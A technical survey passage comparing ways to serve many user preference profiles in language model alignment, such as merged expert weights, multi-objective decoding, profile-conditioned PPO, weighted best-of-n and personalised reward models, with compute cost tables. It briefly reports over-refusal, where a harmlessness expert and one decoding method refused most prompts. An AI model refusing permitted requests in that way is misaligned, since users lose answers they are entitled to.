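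### One expert per objective

Rewarded Soups trains one policy, or expert, for each objective. For a new profile, it averages the experts' weights $\theta_i$ in the proportions $w_i$ that the profile gives, producing a merged model with weights $\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$. Merging three 7-billion-parameter experts takes about as much arithmetic as generating three tokens. The merged model then answers queries like any other policy. However, each profile has its own merged weights, so requests from users with different profiles can't be batched to share one read of the weights. Most of this problem goes away if the experts differ only in small LoRA matrices.

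Training does not check that averaging the weights of two good policies produces a good policy. Shi and colleagues prove that for the usual KL-penalised objective, the best policy for a mixed profile need not lie between the experts' weights. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that the merged policy can do badly on every objective if the experts differ widely.

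A later method, Bone Soups, trains each expert on a mix of rewards and corrects for the mix when merging. For example, if one expert is trained with 70% weight on the first objective and 30% on the second, and another with the reverse, a user who wants a 60/40 balance gets a merge of three parts of the first expert and one part of the second.

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, combines the experts' token probabilities instead of their weights. Since the best policy for each objective is an exponential tilting of the reference model, raising each expert's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

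$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the best policy for the weighted reward, as long as each expert is the best policy for its own. Applying the rule to whole answers is impossible in practice, so the method picks one token at a time. Suppose the helpfulness expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, and the harmlessness expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the products are 0.43 and 0.31, and the answer begins with "Sure". With equal weights they are 0.28 and 0.42, and it begins with "Sorry".

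In tests on Llama 2 7B with three objectives weighted equally, multi-objective decoding had an overall reward 12.8% higher than Rewarded Soups. It did worse than separate PPO runs when balancing harmlessness against humour, but generally did better than them on Reddit summaries. Every expert must process every token, so three objectives take three times the computation and, without LoRA, three times the memory of one policy.

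### One policy for all profiles

A conditioned policy reads the profile as part of the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. During PPO, they draw a random profile for each rollout and use the same weights in the reward, so the policy learns to follow the line. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained policy listed some at 100% helpful, added advice about laws and licences at 50/50, and refused to answer at 100% harmless.

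It is hard to decide which profiles to sample. Sampling mostly balanced profiles worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the policy with a narrow range of behaviour. After each training batch, the method, called MAESTRO, shifts the sampling distribution towards the profiles with the lowest weighted rewards, so that training concentrates on those the policy currently does worst on.

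Lee and colleagues compared the cost of covering harmlessness and helpfulness with Llama 2 7B, using eleven profiles for the evaluation:

| Method | Policies trained | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One PPO run per profile | 11 | 101.9 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO took about as long as one ordinary PPO run, and its rewards matched or exceeded those of the eleven separate policies. If training works perfectly, a separate policy should do at least as well on its own profile, so probably either the separate runs had not reached their best or training on neighbouring profiles helped MAESTRO. The top of the ranking stayed the same when other reward models scored the answers.

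The five methods compared with MAESTRO did not include best-of-n. As a rough comparison, the timings in *AlpacaFarm* imply that best-of-16 took 5.8 A100-seconds per prompt. At that rate, 8.95 GPU-hours would be enough for about 5,600 queries across all profiles.

A conditioned policy is less convenient when the objectives change. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* that such policies need retraining for every new objective, whereas methods with separate experts need only one more expert. The October results weaken this objection a little. Lee and colleagues tested a MAESTRO policy on a pair of objectives it had not trained on, changing only the line in the prompt, and its answers covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. But helpfulness was in both the training pair and the test pair, so only one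 of the two objectives was new.

### Best-of-n with a weighted reward

With best-of-n, the weights come in after generation. The system scores each candidate on every objective, stores the scores and computes the weighted sum for whichever profile it needs. The table shows four candidates and three profiles, with the weights in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, humour:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
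|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.77** | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.74** | 0.34 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.50 | **0.70** |
| D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Each profile gets a different answer from the same pool, and adding a fourth profile would take a dozen multiplications. Reusing the pool is very useful for choosing weights. Generating and scoring 16 answers to each of 1,000 test prompts takes about 5% of the computation of one PPO run in the worked example, and the developer can then see which answers each of the 66 profiles would get. Reuse saves less computation in everyday use, because two users with different profiles rarely ask exactly the same question.

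Answer D is the most balanced of the four, but no set of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. On every objective, the average score of A, B and C is at least as high as D's, so at least one of them always has a higher weighted sum. Someone who doesn't want any objective neglected needs a different rule, such as picking the answer whose lowest score is highest, which would select D here.

In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) generate 16 candidate blocks for the next 16 tokens, predict how the finished answer would score on each objective, and choose a block using weights that favour whichever objective is doing worst. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o rating answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower rating of an ordinary answer. Their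 method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same search with equal weights and 54.6% for a policy trained with GRPO on equal weights.

The search took 3.3 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 for ordinary best-of-16 and 0.32 for a single answer.

### The worked example with three objectives

In the 7-billion-parameter example, three reward models raise PPO's computation from 20N to 24N per token, or from $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per run. Best-of-16 now scores each candidate three times. It adds $7.8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP to each query, of which scoring accounts for 86%. The table covers all 66 profiles and assumes that training a conditioned policy takes as many rollouts as one ordinary run:

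| Approach | Training runs | Training (FLOP) | Models in memory | Added per query (FLOP) | Queries before best-of-16 costs more, all profiles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One PPO run per profile | 66 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | One per profile in use | 0 | 1,430,000 |
| Merged weights | 3 | $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ | One per profile in use | almost 0 | 54,000 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 3 | $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 3 | $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 56,000 |
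| Conditioned policy | 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 | almost 0 | 22,000 |
| Best-of-16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | $7.8 \times 10^{14}$ | – |

Best-of-16 takes less total computation than separate PPO runs until each profile receives about 22,000 queries. This threshold is half the single-profile figure because scoring takes three times as much computation, but each profile has to reach it separately, and an unpopular one might never do so.

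Best-of-n uses less computation than the other methods only at much lower query counts. If queries are spread evenly, it uses less than merged weights up to about 820 queries per profile, and less than a conditioned policy up to about 330. If the 66 profiles get a million queries between them, best-of-16 uses less computation than 66 PPO runs but 46 times as much as a conditioned policy. So having many profiles is a strong reason not to run PPO once for each, but a much weaker reason to use best-of-n.

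Real traffic is uneven, so a developer can save compute by combining methods. If half of those million queries use one profile, a single PPO run for that profile replaces $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP of sampling with $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP of training. Best-of-n can serve the remaining queries.

Best-of-n compares better with PPO if one reward model scores all the objectives in a single pass. Son and colleagues used such a model, ArmoRM, in an experiment with five objectives. In the worked example, this would return the break-even volume against separate PPO runs to 43,000 queries per profile. The developer could also add an objective without retraining any policy, a benefit that is hard to measure in FLOP but matters if the objectives change every month.

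### Weights that don't mean what they say

Separately trained reward models may use different scales. If harmlessness scores range from −5 to 5 and honesty scores from 0.4 to 0.6, harmlessness decides almost every selection even when the profile weights them equally. An objective's influence on the selection is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores among the candidates.

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, compared the spreads of three scorers based on DPO and found a ratio of 6.4 to 4.5 to 1 for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They calculate that with equal weights, harmlessness would have 52% of the influence and honesty only 9%. To correct this, they subtract each scorer's average over the candidates and divide by its standard deviation. Without this normalization, the judge's average honesty rating fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and quality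 from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety hardly changed.

That pattern fits the explanation, but the test removed normalisation everywhere in the system. This also made the reward scores negligible next to another part of the selection rule, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the mismatch between objectives. Normalisation can go wrong when all the candidates are equally safe, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences in the safety score into large ones. Measuring each scorer's spread once, over many prompts, would avoid this.

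PPO with a weighted reward has the same problem, and correcting it means training the policy again. With best-of-n, a developer who discovers the mistake can rescale the stored scores instead.

Their full method, also called Swiss-Knife, uses the scorers at every step of an answer. A 3-billion-parameter model proposes seven continuations, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons helps choose one. A language model judged answers to 120 prompts under each of seven profiles, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty:

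| Method | Average score | Score with equal weights | Range across profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.028 |
| Single answer | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.030 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.022 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.703 | 0.763 | 0.220 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.474 | 0.446 | 0.048 |

Best-of-7 did no better than a single answer. Multi-objective decoding, which had done well in its own paper, refused two thirds of the prompts. Rewarded Soups looks unreliable because of its worst score, 0.543, which came from the profile with all the weight on harmlessness. That profile merges nothing and uses only the harmlessness expert, which had learned to refuse too much. With equal weighting, which does merge the experts, Rewarded Soups did slightly better than best-of-7.

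The overall score treats every profile alike, so it doesn't measure whether users got answers that matched their weights. Karmakar and colleagues found that the weights had little effect even with their own method. The correlation between an objective's weight and its rating was 0.21, which was not statistically significant, and putting all the weight on honesty gave less honest answers than some mixed profiles did. If nearby profiles, or even distant ones, produce similar answers, a developer doesn't need to serve 66 profiles separately. The method was also slow, generating 2.1 tokens per second compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model.

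### Reward models for individual people

Weighting shared objectives works only if the objectives cover what people disagree about. Someone may prefer short sentences or examples from cricket, and no weighting of helpfulness and humour can express that. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) explains that an ordinary reward model is in effect trained for a single user with everyone's average preferences. If 60% of people prefer the brief answer to a question, such a model can satisfy at most 60% of people, however much data it is trained on.

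A separate reward model for each person would need far more comparisons than most people would ever make, given the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found. PPO needs the same reward model, so this is not a reason to prefer PPO to best-of-n sampling. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for each user often adds little, and suggests that this is because one person's data is too scarce and noisy.

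*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing reward models do without personal data. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, the model must choose between a good answer that meets the list and an otherwise good answer that ignores it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer at most 75.9% of the time in each of three subject areas. When it was also given the list, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

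Comparing answers is easy once the user's preferences are known, so the hard part is finding them out. Giving reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely preferences, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no history. This method suits best-of-n sampling with a grader that follows written criteria, because a new user requires only a new list, not more training.

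The same study is one of the few to run best-of-16 and PPO with the same reward models. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a language model judged how fully its answers met each user's list. A single answer from the untrained policy scored 0.136 on average.

| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork 1B | 0.190 | 0.165 |
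| Skywork 8B | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 3B | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.179 | 0.077 |

PPO far outperformed best-of-16 with two of the six reward models but did worse with the other four, and with two of those four it left the policy worse than before training. Best-of-16 improved results with all six, but never by as much as PPO's two good runs. PPO had no KL penalty, so overoptimization may explain its failures, and a normal penalty might have prevented some of them. This variation matters for a developer with dozens of profiles, because someone would have to check every policy for a failed run.

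### Finding the right answer in the pool

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, argue that a model can usually already write something suited to the user, and that the problem is selecting it. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 64 candidates for each task, such as a headline in a particular journalist's style, with some of the user's history in the prompt. They then measured each candidate's word overlap with what the user had written. Choosing the candidate with the most overlap kept improving results up to n = 64. The best of four general reward models captured at most 23% of that gain on any of nine datasets, and it did no better than a single sample on the three datasets of questions that call for long answers.

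The possible gain is probably smaller than it looks, because picking the highest overlap out of 64 also picks up lucky matches that no selector could predict. A second measure of word overlap agreed on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of the pools, which suggests that luck plays a large part.

A scorer with only 2.8 million parameters, trained to read the policy's internal state instead of the text, chose better on every dataset than all four general reward models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. A large model fine-tuned for the task did better still. The small scorer took 0.1 milliseconds to score 64 candidates, compared with 2.4 seconds for a large reward model, although the large models ran on slower software. In the worked example, scoring that takes almost no compute would raise the break-even volume to about 120,000 queries per profile, even if PPO used the same scorer.

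Ma and colleagues also tested six reward models that adapt to each user from a handful of labelled comparisons. The best was slightly ahead of the tiny scorer, which needs no such labels. When they gave each user somebody else's personal settings, the quality of the selected answers hardly changed for any of the trained methods. The prompt already contained the user's profile, so all 64 candidates were written for that person and the only remaining step was to pick the best one. Best-of-n therefore contributed little to the personalisation in this experiment.

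Prompts matter most for unusual tastes, because best-of-16 will rarely find an answer that the model almost never writes. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses Huang and colleagues' lower bound on regret, which grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient. If one user likes a quarter of what the model writes and another likes 1%, the second user's bound is five times as high, even with equally accurate reward models. The second user's reward model is also likely to be less accurate, because fewer people share that taste and provide data about it.

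A prompt can make the rare answer common before sampling starts, but how well this works depends on the model. Fu and colleagues write two prompts per objective, one that encourages it and one that discourages it, and favour tokens that are more likely under the first than the second. On one dataset, the method raised Llama 2 7B's average reward from 0.15 to 0.50, while PPO reached 2.73. On another, applying the method to a supervised model gave 1.16, close to PPO's 1.29. Where prompting fails, training may still make the rare answers more common.

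Personal reward models also raise a privacy problem. Best-of-n always returns the top-scoring candidate, so a small change in the scores can change which answer it returns. Jain and colleagues describe how an attacker could repeatedly send carefully chosen prompts to find out whether a particular comparison was in the reward model's training data. They add random noise to the scores before selection, which hides any one person's contribution. With one type of noise, this method is the same as soft best-of-n. In their analysis, a moderate amount of noise need not make the answers worse, because best-of-n with an imperfect reward model benefits from softer selection.
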